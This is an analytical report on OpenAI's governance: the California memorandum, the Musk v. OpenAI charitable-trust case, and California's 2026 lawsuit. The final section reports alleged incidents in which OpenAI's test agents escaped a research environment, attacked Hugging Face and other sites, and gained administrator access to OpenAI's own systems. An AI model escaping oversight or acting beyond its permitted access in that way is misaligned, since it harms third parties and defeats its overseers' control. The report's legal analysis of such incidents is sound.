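The California memorandum of understanding appears to be binding, although people sometimes use that title for documents they do not intend to be binding. Its commitments follow the words "It is therefore agreed", San Francisco's Superior Court decides disputes (paragraph 24), and it ends only if both sides consent in writing (paragraph 27).

OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the memorandum calls the commitments "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact. Paragraph 8, for instance, states that the Group's certificate "contains" the safety-only clause. OpenAI could say that this was true at signing and was not a promise about later years. The attorney general could answer that most of the paragraphs describe what OpenAI "will" do, and that a termination clause would have little point if the commitments expired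 when the deal closed. I think the attorney general has the stronger argument, but no court has decided the question.

The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation. OpenAI Group, which builds the models, is not a party, so a suit under the memorandum would be against the Foundation for failing to make the Group comply.

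The memorandum contains no penalty for a breach and no procedure for undoing the recapitalization. A court could probably order OpenAI to keep a definite promise, such as publishing an annual report, but ordering directors to "consider only the Mission" would be much harder. Because the memorandum is not a court order, the attorney general would have to file a new case and prove the breach. If OpenAI had accepted the same terms in a court judgment, a breach could have been contempt of court.

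The memorandum gives nobody else a stated right to sue, and its paragraph 23 limits the terms to the parties. When the EyesOnOpenAI coalition became worried in 2026 about OpenAI's planned share offering, it could only write to Bonta. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected them.

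California Attorney General Bonta gave up very little. He agreed not to object to the recapitalization itself, on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete (paragraph 22), and otherwise reserved all his rights (paragraph 28), so he could still sue over later conduct. He later sued over a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as the legal grounds.

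The commitments get their force from different places:

| Commitment | What makes it binding | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors | The Group's certificate; paragraph 2 | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The Group's certificate; paragraph 8 | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general, through the Foundation |
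| The committee can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the Group; paragraphs 9 to 11 | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Annual reports, meetings and notice | The memorandum and the Delaware statement | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation's directors must serve the mission | Delaware charity law, repeated in paragraph 5 | The attorneys general; possibly a dissenting director |

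A future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum without asking a judge. The requirements for reports, meetings and notice would then lose their basis in California. The safety-only clause would stay in the Group's certificate until someone amended it, and the duty of the Foundation's directors would continue because it never depended on the memorandum.

### The OpenAI Charter and the safety framework

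Paragraph 4 requires the Group to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the Group "will use to execute the Mission". In the Charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity and commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

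A lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions, but its legal effect is uncertain. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed it, pointed out that the promise to stop competing would bind the company only if it were in the Group's certificate, and it is not. OpenAI could also argue that paragraph 4 requires it only to publish the Charter. Even so, an attorney general could use the Charter as evidence of what the mission means. If OpenAI raced a careful rival to build AGI, it would have to explain how that fitted its published principles.

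The memorandum does not name the Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains OpenAI's risk thresholds and its promise to halt development of some models. The nearest reference is in paragraph 11, which allows the committee to stop a release even if the "applicable risk thresholds" would permit it. The committee can therefore be stricter than the framework, but the paragraph does not require OpenAI to have a framework, follow it or keep it as strict as it is now. Under paragraph 25, no understanding outside the document binds the parties, so the attorney general could not easily claim that they had all assumed the framework was included.

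OpenAI can therefore rewrite its framework without notifying the attorney general, and violating the framework does not automatically breach the memorandum. The attorney general would have to show something more, such as that the Group's directors ignored the framework to protect revenue, which would bring the case under paragraph 8.

There was reason to leave the framework out, because testing methods change quickly and a contract that froze the 2025 thresholds might have become useless or even harmful. But the attorneys general could have required notice of changes to the framework without freezing it, as they did for changes to the committee's authority.

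### The word "safely"

Soon after the deal, critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in the annual tax return that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, released in November 2025, it said only "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

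Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the forms year by year and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022. Earlier forms mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 form was the first with no reference to safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported for Fortune that "safely" had been in every previous filing, but the filings quoted in the same article show otherwise.

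Neither the Foundation's mission nor the Group's now explicitly refers to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, therefore expects that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He also criticises the attorneys general for allowing the change.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried disagrees. In an interview reported by Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he called the removal "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation has a veto on safety questions.

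The wording of the nonprofit's certificate supports Fried on the narrow point. The IRS can use the tax form to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption, but the directors' duty comes from the certificate. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes the version OpenAI adopted in 2020, whose "specific purpose" is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, the same wording as the new tax form. Safety appears in the next sentence, which lists things the corporation "may also" do, including supporting efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology". So the new tax form brought OpenAI's description of its mission closer to a legal purpose it had already had for years.

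The petitioners considered it unlawful to apply the 2020 wording to assets donated earlier, because that wording dropped a commitment to seek to open-source technology. A court that agreed might apply the 2015 purpose to those assets, but that would not help a safety case much because the 2015 purpose contains no safety language. Someone could even use it to argue that OpenAI should publish powerful models for anyone to download.

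Ebrahim's broader worry still holds. Paragraph 8 tells directors to consider only the mission, so its effect depends on what the mission requires. The mission requires AGI to benefit humanity, so a director who approved a reckless release can argue that a faster release brings more benefit. If the mission required AGI to be safe, that director would have broken an explicit term. The attorneys general have a good answer to the director's argument in the OpenAI Charter and in their own letter of September 2025, in which they treated safe deployment as part of the mission. Delaware's press release also describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution". But they would have to win that argument in court, which would be easier if the mission itself included the word "safe".

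### How much the new powers are worth

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, saw the deal's safety-only clause and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can act if the directors neglect it.

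These powers look strong compared with OpenAI's 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority stockholder with no say over safety, but weaker compared with the structure OpenAI had before. From 2019 to 2025, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit was supposed to control any AGI the company built. Now the mission has that priority only in safety and security, and the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain counted both changes as losses, but thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more in practice than before, because they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

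The most common objection is that the two boards overlap. At the start, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, so the directors would have to dismiss themselves to dismiss that board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

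The memorandum has three fairly modest remedies for the overlap. Within a year, a second director must serve only on the Foundation's board (paragraph 14). Directors on both boards must take annual training about their duties (paragraph 21), which the Group's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers. Most of the Group's directors must be independent (paragraph 15), but the Group's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete argued that four of the eight original directors might not qualify, which would have left the board one short of an independent majority. Altman was an employee, and the other three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its success.

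The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. The safety-only clause forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but a director might easily think of the Foundation's wealth as part of the mission, since the money is for charity.

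The committee's veto still has value. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, and a veto can influence a company's plans even when unused. But the committee's members are part-time directors who depend largely on the Group to tell them what its models can do. If they miss a danger or accept a bad argument, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear right to challenge them, and the conditions do not ensure that the attorneys general will know in time.

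The conditions may also change. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

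## Musk v. OpenAI: a donor's charitable-trust claim

Elon Musk spent almost two years in federal court trying to prove that OpenAI had broken the terms of his gifts. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The judge did settle some points about who can sue. Many other private plaintiffs could also fail because they sued too late.

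Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and co-chaired it with Sam Altman. He gave about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. He also paid $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020, continuing for more than two years after he left the board in February 2018. Fortune (2025) had earlier put his gifts at around $45 million.

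Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August, according to OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually made 26 claims. The judge dismissed many of them and postponed others, including antitrust claims, to a later phase. In October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that the founders had made an implied contract with him. That left claims for breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit).

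Musk said he donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it make its technology open source, publishing it for others to use, and that it remain a nonprofit. He alleged that OpenAI broke both conditions by becoming a closed, for-profit company.

The founders had agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but neither term in Musk's trust claim concerned safety practices such as testing, safeguards or the release of a dangerous model. If Musk had won on the open-source term, OpenAI might even have become less safe, since a developer cannot recall a powerful model after publishing it.

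### How a gift can become a trust

Most gifts to charities do not create a trust. A charitable trust requires an intention to create one, property to hold in trust, and a charitable purpose. Under the third Restatement of Trusts, a gift to a hospital for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. If the hospital spent the research money on a car park, a plaintiff with standing could sue.

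Musk had no signed agreement, unlike the donor in the 2005 UCLA case about a professorship. The judge noted in March 2025 that the only record of any terms was a series of emails, according to Courthouse News. Musk therefore had to show that the founders' emails amounted to a condition on his gifts.

### The March 2025 ruling

In December 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until trial. He had to show that he was likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Strength on one point could make up for some weakness on another. At a hearing in February, Gonzalez Rogers criticised his filings as vague and broad but told the lawyers that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*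 (2025).

The judge refused the injunction in March because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She found the emails "highly suggestive", because Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had reassured Musk about OpenAI's motives when he seemed upset. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

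The rest of the ruling was more favorable to Musk. Local News Matters reported that the judge saw "significant and irreparable harm" in using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered him an expedited trial of the trust claim in autumn 2025.

Commentators disagreed about how encouraging this was. The writer Garrison Lovely thought the judge had signalled that the claim could succeed if someone with clear standing, such as an attorney general, brought it. A pseudonymous blogger who was not a lawyer replied in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* that standing was not the obstacle, because the judge had accepted Musk's standing for the time being. She doubted whether OpenAI had ever made him a binding promise, and she had said that preventing a breach would serve the public interest only "if a trust was indeed created".

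The blogger seems right about the ruling. But Lovely may still be right about attorneys general, who can enforce the purpose in OpenAI's founding certificate without proving any promise to Musk.

### Standing despite gifts through an intermediary

OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the parties do not really dispute any important fact. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026.

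OpenAI's most original argument was that Musk had not given it any of the money. At first he paid YC.org, which accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend which charities should receive the money, but the fund owns it and may ignore the advice. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his legal interest in the money in exchange for the deduction. It added that no court had let such a donor sue the charity that finally received the gift.

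OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue his own fund over excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Philip Pinkert had no right to advise the fund about its fees, whereas Musk had a right to advise his funds to give to OpenAI and had used it. Neither side could name a time when the intermediaries had failed to pass his money on. Musk was also suing over conditions on a gift, and Pinkert's gift had none. She wrote that if OpenAI were right, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

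This was generous to Musk. OpenAI had also argued that he had no power to impose binding restrictions on what the funds gave, and that the funds had imposed none themselves. The judge's reasoning explains why Musk kept an interest in where the money went, but it is less clear how he could have imposed terms on money that was no longer his. An appeal court might side with OpenAI on this.

The judge also confirmed that Musk could sue as the trust's settlor under the third Restatement. In response to OpenAI, she said that California courts treat the Restatement as guidance when it is updated and need not adopt it phrase by phrase. She also did not accept that a donor must have a right to get the money back, since UCLA's donor had no such right.

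In a footnote to the order, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142, California's statutory list of people who may sue over a charitable trust, does not cover a Delaware corporation. She reasoned that OpenAI has its headquarters in California, built up its charitable assets there and allegedly broke its duties there. If other judges follow her, a dissenting OpenAI director would have a clear right to sue under California law, even without being a donor. However, a federal trial judge's reading of a state statute does not bind California's courts, and the footnote does not discuss OpenAI's argument that the code defines "corporation" more narrowly.

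Finally, OpenAI argued that there was no trust because Musk's terms merely repeated its own mission, so his gifts must have been for general purposes. The judge rejected this too, reasoning that a gift to a research hospital to support medical research can create a trust even though such research is already part of the hospital's work. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms to the gifts.

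This part of the ruling helps donors who care about safety. If someone gives money to an AI charity on condition that the charity spend it on safe AI, the gift can create a trust even if the charity has already promised to make AI safe. The donor must still prove that the gift carried that condition.

### Why the claim was too late

The trial in the case, formally *Musk v. Altman*, began on 27 April 2026 in Oakland and lasted about three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could have rejected their finding. On 18 May they took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for suing (Michigan Public, 2026). They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their finding covered both the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment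 claims.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding immediately. She said in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, which was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, the same as for fraud, and two years for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it, which may be later than the wrong itself. A plaintiff who has good reason to be suspicious therefore can't wait for proof.

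Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024. His trust claim was therefore too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. For unjust enrichment the equivalent date was August 2022. The January order contains plenty of evidence that he knew a good deal by then:

- In 2017, by his own testimony, he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". He then stopped his quarterly payments.
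- In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit subsidiary. Musk did not reply.
- In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the new "capped-profit" company. Musk asked Altman to make it explicit that he had no financial interest in it.
- In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced that it was investing $1 billion in the subsidiary.
- In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". He added that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

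The 2020 comment is particularly damaging because it concerns both of the terms Musk later tried to enforce. Counting from the date of his first lawsuit would not have made his claim timely either, because he filed it in February 2024, more than three years after everything on the list.

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. In 2019 Altman told him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". But the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the returns only after investors reached it. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap. Musk said he discovered the truth only in 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion investment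 from Microsoft.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers thought this dispute was real enough to need a trial, at least for the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. That is consistent with her decision in May, because at summary judgment she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, while the jurors at trial could disbelieve him.

The rule is hard on people who object to a gradual change. If Musk had sued over OpenAI LP in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that investors' returns were capped. A judge might well have found no breach. By the time those protections looked weak, he had known about the subsidiary for years. A donor's best option in that position is probably to sue early and risk losing, or to get a written agreement extending the deadline.

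The court dismissed Musk's claim against Microsoft along with the rest, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, so he had to prove that it knew of a breach by OpenAI's leaders and gave them substantial help. In January the judge had found enough evidence that Microsoft knew to allow a trial. That evidence included a 2018 statement by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who wrote that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had meant to pay for "a closed, for profit thing". But the claim depended on the breach Musk alleged against OpenAI, and he had sued too late over that.

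### The arguments that nobody decided

OpenAI's main defence on the merits was that Musk's donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Before the trial, the company pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts. It also said it had spent Musk's $38 million "exactly as intended and in service of the mission", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). The founding certificate helps Musk only modestly on open source, because it commits OpenAI to "seek to open source technology" when "applicable", which a company could do while keeping a great deal secret.

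Musk's best evidence came from the autumn of 2017, when the founders feared that donations would never pay for artificial general intelligence. On 20 September he told them by email that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent similar assurances through a board member who worked for Musk.

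Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the case, are much less reassuring. In November 2017 he wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's fourth founder, "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social mission. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

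These notes are strong evidence that Brockman was not candid with Musk, but weaker evidence of a trust. Musk had already given most of the money by late 2017, so a promise made then could hardly have been a condition of the earlier gifts. It could more plausibly have been a condition of the office costs he paid afterwards, which came to just under $10 million after he left the board.

OpenAI also used Musk's plans against him. He had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which suggests he did not consider independence from business essential. Musk could reply that he had insisted throughout those talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Using a car company's profits to support a charity is different from turning the charity into a company. In March 2025, the judge treated the proposal as evidence against him, but no one had to decide what he meant by it.

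OpenAI's lawyers told the court that restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. The result also helps the company's case, because the OpenAI Foundation came out with a stake worth about $130 billion. By OpenAI's count, donors gave a total of about $133 million between 2016 and 2020. It is difficult to call the charity looted, as Musk did in his testimony, when its stake is worth around a thousand times those donations.

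But the Foundation's stake does not fully answer Musk's claim. Under *Holt*, the 1964 California case about a college of osteopathy, a charity commits a breach if it uses its assets for a different purpose, even a good one. If Musk's terms were binding, OpenAI could not satisfy them by making the Foundation rich. The stake would then matter mostly to the court's choice of remedy.

### Remedies and the attorneys general

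Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains. News organisations put the amount at $134 billion, $150 billion or as much as $180 billion. Fortune reported that the money would have gone to a charitable trust, and Musk said it should return to OpenAI's nonprofit.

None of this would have required OpenAI to test a model or delay a release. New leaders might or might not have been more careful. Giving the nonprofit more money would not by itself have changed how it used its control over the business.

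Musk got little help from the attorneys general. California's attorney general refused his request to sue in the state's name. When Musk made the office a defendant in his own case, it took no position on the merits and asked the judge for a dismissal, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Delaware's attorney general filed a friend-of-the-court brief when Musk was seeking an injunction, and Musk responded.

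By the time of the trial, both officials had agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, on conditions that included new powers over safety. Musk was therefore asking a judge to undo a structure that the public's representatives had accepted. If he had won, the court would have had to decide what to do about the conditions, because the safety-only clause is in the certificate of the company he wanted to unwind.

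### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said, "This war is not over."

An appeal would be difficult to win. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called the verdict "a very fact-based decision" in Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. Raffi Melkonian, a specialist in appeals, said appeals of jury verdicts are "very hard to win", particularly when they concern deadlines for suing. Appeal judges mainly correct errors of law, but the jury's finding was about what Musk knew and when.

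He would have a better chance if he could show that the trial judge had misstated the test for when the period begins. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* expects the appeal to be decided on a narrow question of this kind. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to prove that the trust existed, and OpenAI could again argue that he had no standing.

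### What a donor could do about a safety promise

Musk showed that a donor can take a charitable-trust claim against an AI company to trial. He also obtained emails and private notes that OpenAI would not otherwise have published. Other critics later used evidence from the trial in petitions to California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue and does not need to be a donor.

Few people could bring a case like Musk's. He had given tens of millions of dollars, he had emails in which the founders answered his demands, and he could pay for years of litigation. OpenAI now raises money mainly from investors, who buy shares rather than make gifts. The current version of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, more than four years after Musk's last payment, so he could hardly have made compliance with it a condition of his gifts.

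The deadline for suing would be less of a problem in a safety dispute if the breach were a single event. A donor who learned that OpenAI had released a model in violation of a gift agreement would have plenty of time to sue, but very little time to prevent harm. Musk waited about three months for a ruling on his request for an injunction, which the court denied because it was uncertain whether a trust existed. A clear written condition would have removed much of that uncertainty.

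Gradual weakening of a safety policy is closer to Musk's situation. Suppose a company relaxes its testing rules a little every year and announces each change. A donor may have no convincing claim of breach after the first change, and by the fifth may have known about the trend for more than three years. Each change might count as a new breach with its own deadline for suing, but the donor would have to show that the change itself broke the agreement.

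A donor who wanted an enforceable safety promise would do better to copy the UCLA gift than Musk's. The agreement could name the tests the charity must run, require a yearly report on them, and send any unspent money to another charity if the recipient stopped running them. The donor would then have a specific term to enforce and a regular way to check compliance. The agreement would bind the charity, but it would reach a for-profit subsidiary only if the subsidiary also signed or the charity promised to use its control of the subsidiary to carry out the terms.

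## California's response to OpenAI's 2026 safety incidents

The commitments OpenAI made to California and Delaware in October 2025 faced their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. According to the complaint the California Attorney General filed in November, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

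The 2025 conditions did not fit this kind of accident well. They let the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, but OpenAI was still testing these models, and it is unclear whether the committee can stop a test. OpenAI's promise to give the attorney general "timely information" might cover a loss of control, but OpenAI could not have warned the state about an attack it had not noticed. It could have given an earlier warning only if it had recognised what was happening in the preceding weeks, when, the state alleges, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

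### The first year under the conditions

Around the first anniversary of the deal, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its commitments. The grades come from opponents, who had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 to complain about OpenAI's board structure. Still, the campaigners accept that OpenAI kept at least one promise.

That promise, in paragraph 14 of the California memorandum, was to have a second director, in addition to Zico Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. But two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both and oversee themselves. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum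 requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

Paragraph 14 refers to a "current" director, so on a strict reading OpenAI may have had to take someone off the Group's board instead of recruiting a newcomer. An attorney general seems unlikely to sue over this, since someone who has never served on the Group's board is at least as independent of it as someone who has just left. The campaigners suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image during the uproar over Hugging Face, but that motive would not affect whether OpenAI complied.

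Two of the 11 directors are too few to dismiss the Group's board, but they can ask questions and object. They may also be able to sue over the charity's purpose without challenging their own decisions as directors of the business.

The report card is less persuasive on the committee's staffing. It says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, and it expresses doubt that the Foundation has done so. Its evidence is mostly indirect. It cites a November 2025 warning from the Not For Private Gain coalition about relying on a handful of part-time directors. It also says OpenAI has closed four safety teams since the restructuring, including its Preparedness team just before the attack. But its own longer account spreads the closures over about two years, and OpenAI closed the first team, Superalignment, in 2024. The loss of the Preparedness team is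 still worrying, because the committee depends on the Group's staff to tell it what the models can do, but that loss doesn't show how many people work for the committee itself.

After the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger state rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners reply that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

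The same objection might apply to OpenAI's pauses. The company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint. It also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn. If the committee required these decisions, the 2025 conditions changed what OpenAI did. If executives made them on their own, they could have decided to carry on instead, and the attorneys general would have had no specific promise to enforce.

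The usefulness of the Group's annual mission report for safety depends on whether OpenAI uses it to explain failures such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could probably satisfy the memorandum with a report that covers only new products and charitable grants and gives the attorney general very little information about risk.

### Requests to reopen the deal

Before the attack, critics were already asking Bonta to revisit the deal. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, sent him during the Musk trial. The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they stood to gain, and that charitable assets might have enriched investors. It also questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives.

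Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition, suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's approval. If it did, Bonta could argue that he was free to object again because his agreement depended on accurate and complete information. But the coalition's press release does not identify a fact that Bonta lacked, and undoing a restructuring after investors have relied on it would be far harder than blocking it beforehand.

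A second letter that month contained a more specific accusation, about Cerebras, a chip company that signed a contract with OpenAI worth about $20 billion roughly two months after the memorandum. According to the report card, Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. The coalition argued, as quoted by ArcaMax, that these holdings triggered the approval procedures for self-dealing by a charity's directors in section 5233 of California's Corporations Code.

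This is the kind of dispute that charity law handles best, because a court can compare the price the directors agreed with a fair one. But OpenAI could argue, as it did about section 5142 in the Musk case, that the section covers only charities organised under California law. It could also argue that its business, not the Foundation, bought the chips.

The remedies campaigners have asked for are mostly financial too. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argues that Bonta could require OpenAI to transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits. It cites as a precedent the California Wellness Foundation, which it says exists because earlier attorneys general acted. Such a transfer might protect the money, but the business would still test its models as before, possibly with less supervision from the charity.

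After the attack, officials elsewhere made demands directly about safety. Fifteen state attorneys general signed a joint letter to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

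That last demand would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, which neither the 2025 conditions nor charity law does. But the letter cannot compel OpenAI to stop. The signatories said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they could enforce in their own states. Neither California nor Delaware signed the letter.

### The complaint of 16 November 2026

Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

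The complaint's first page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to mislead the public. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of many people.

Much of the case is about the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. OpenAI had said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The California Attorney General alleges that these statements were misleading, that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI had also deliberately left out or removed protections that its public models have. According to Headwaters Wire, one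 of the policies was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring that the company allegedly never put in place.

The state also describes a pattern of attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. In its account, some agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

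The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release about the suit, gives the number of incidents as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. The count does not show how serious each incident was. It might include both an agent that briefly used a website without permission and one that attacked a company for days. The incidents are also still allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", and OpenAI will be able to contest them.

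*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state wants financial penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also wants OpenAI to give up gains from the alleged violations and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The court order matters more for safety than the penalty, whose size depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. The complaint alleges about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. Counting each of those would bring the penalty to $44 million per defendant, still a tiny fraction of the value of the Foundation's stake. A court that counted every customer who saw a misleading statement could reach a far larger sum.

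OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment, its term for these incidents, seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

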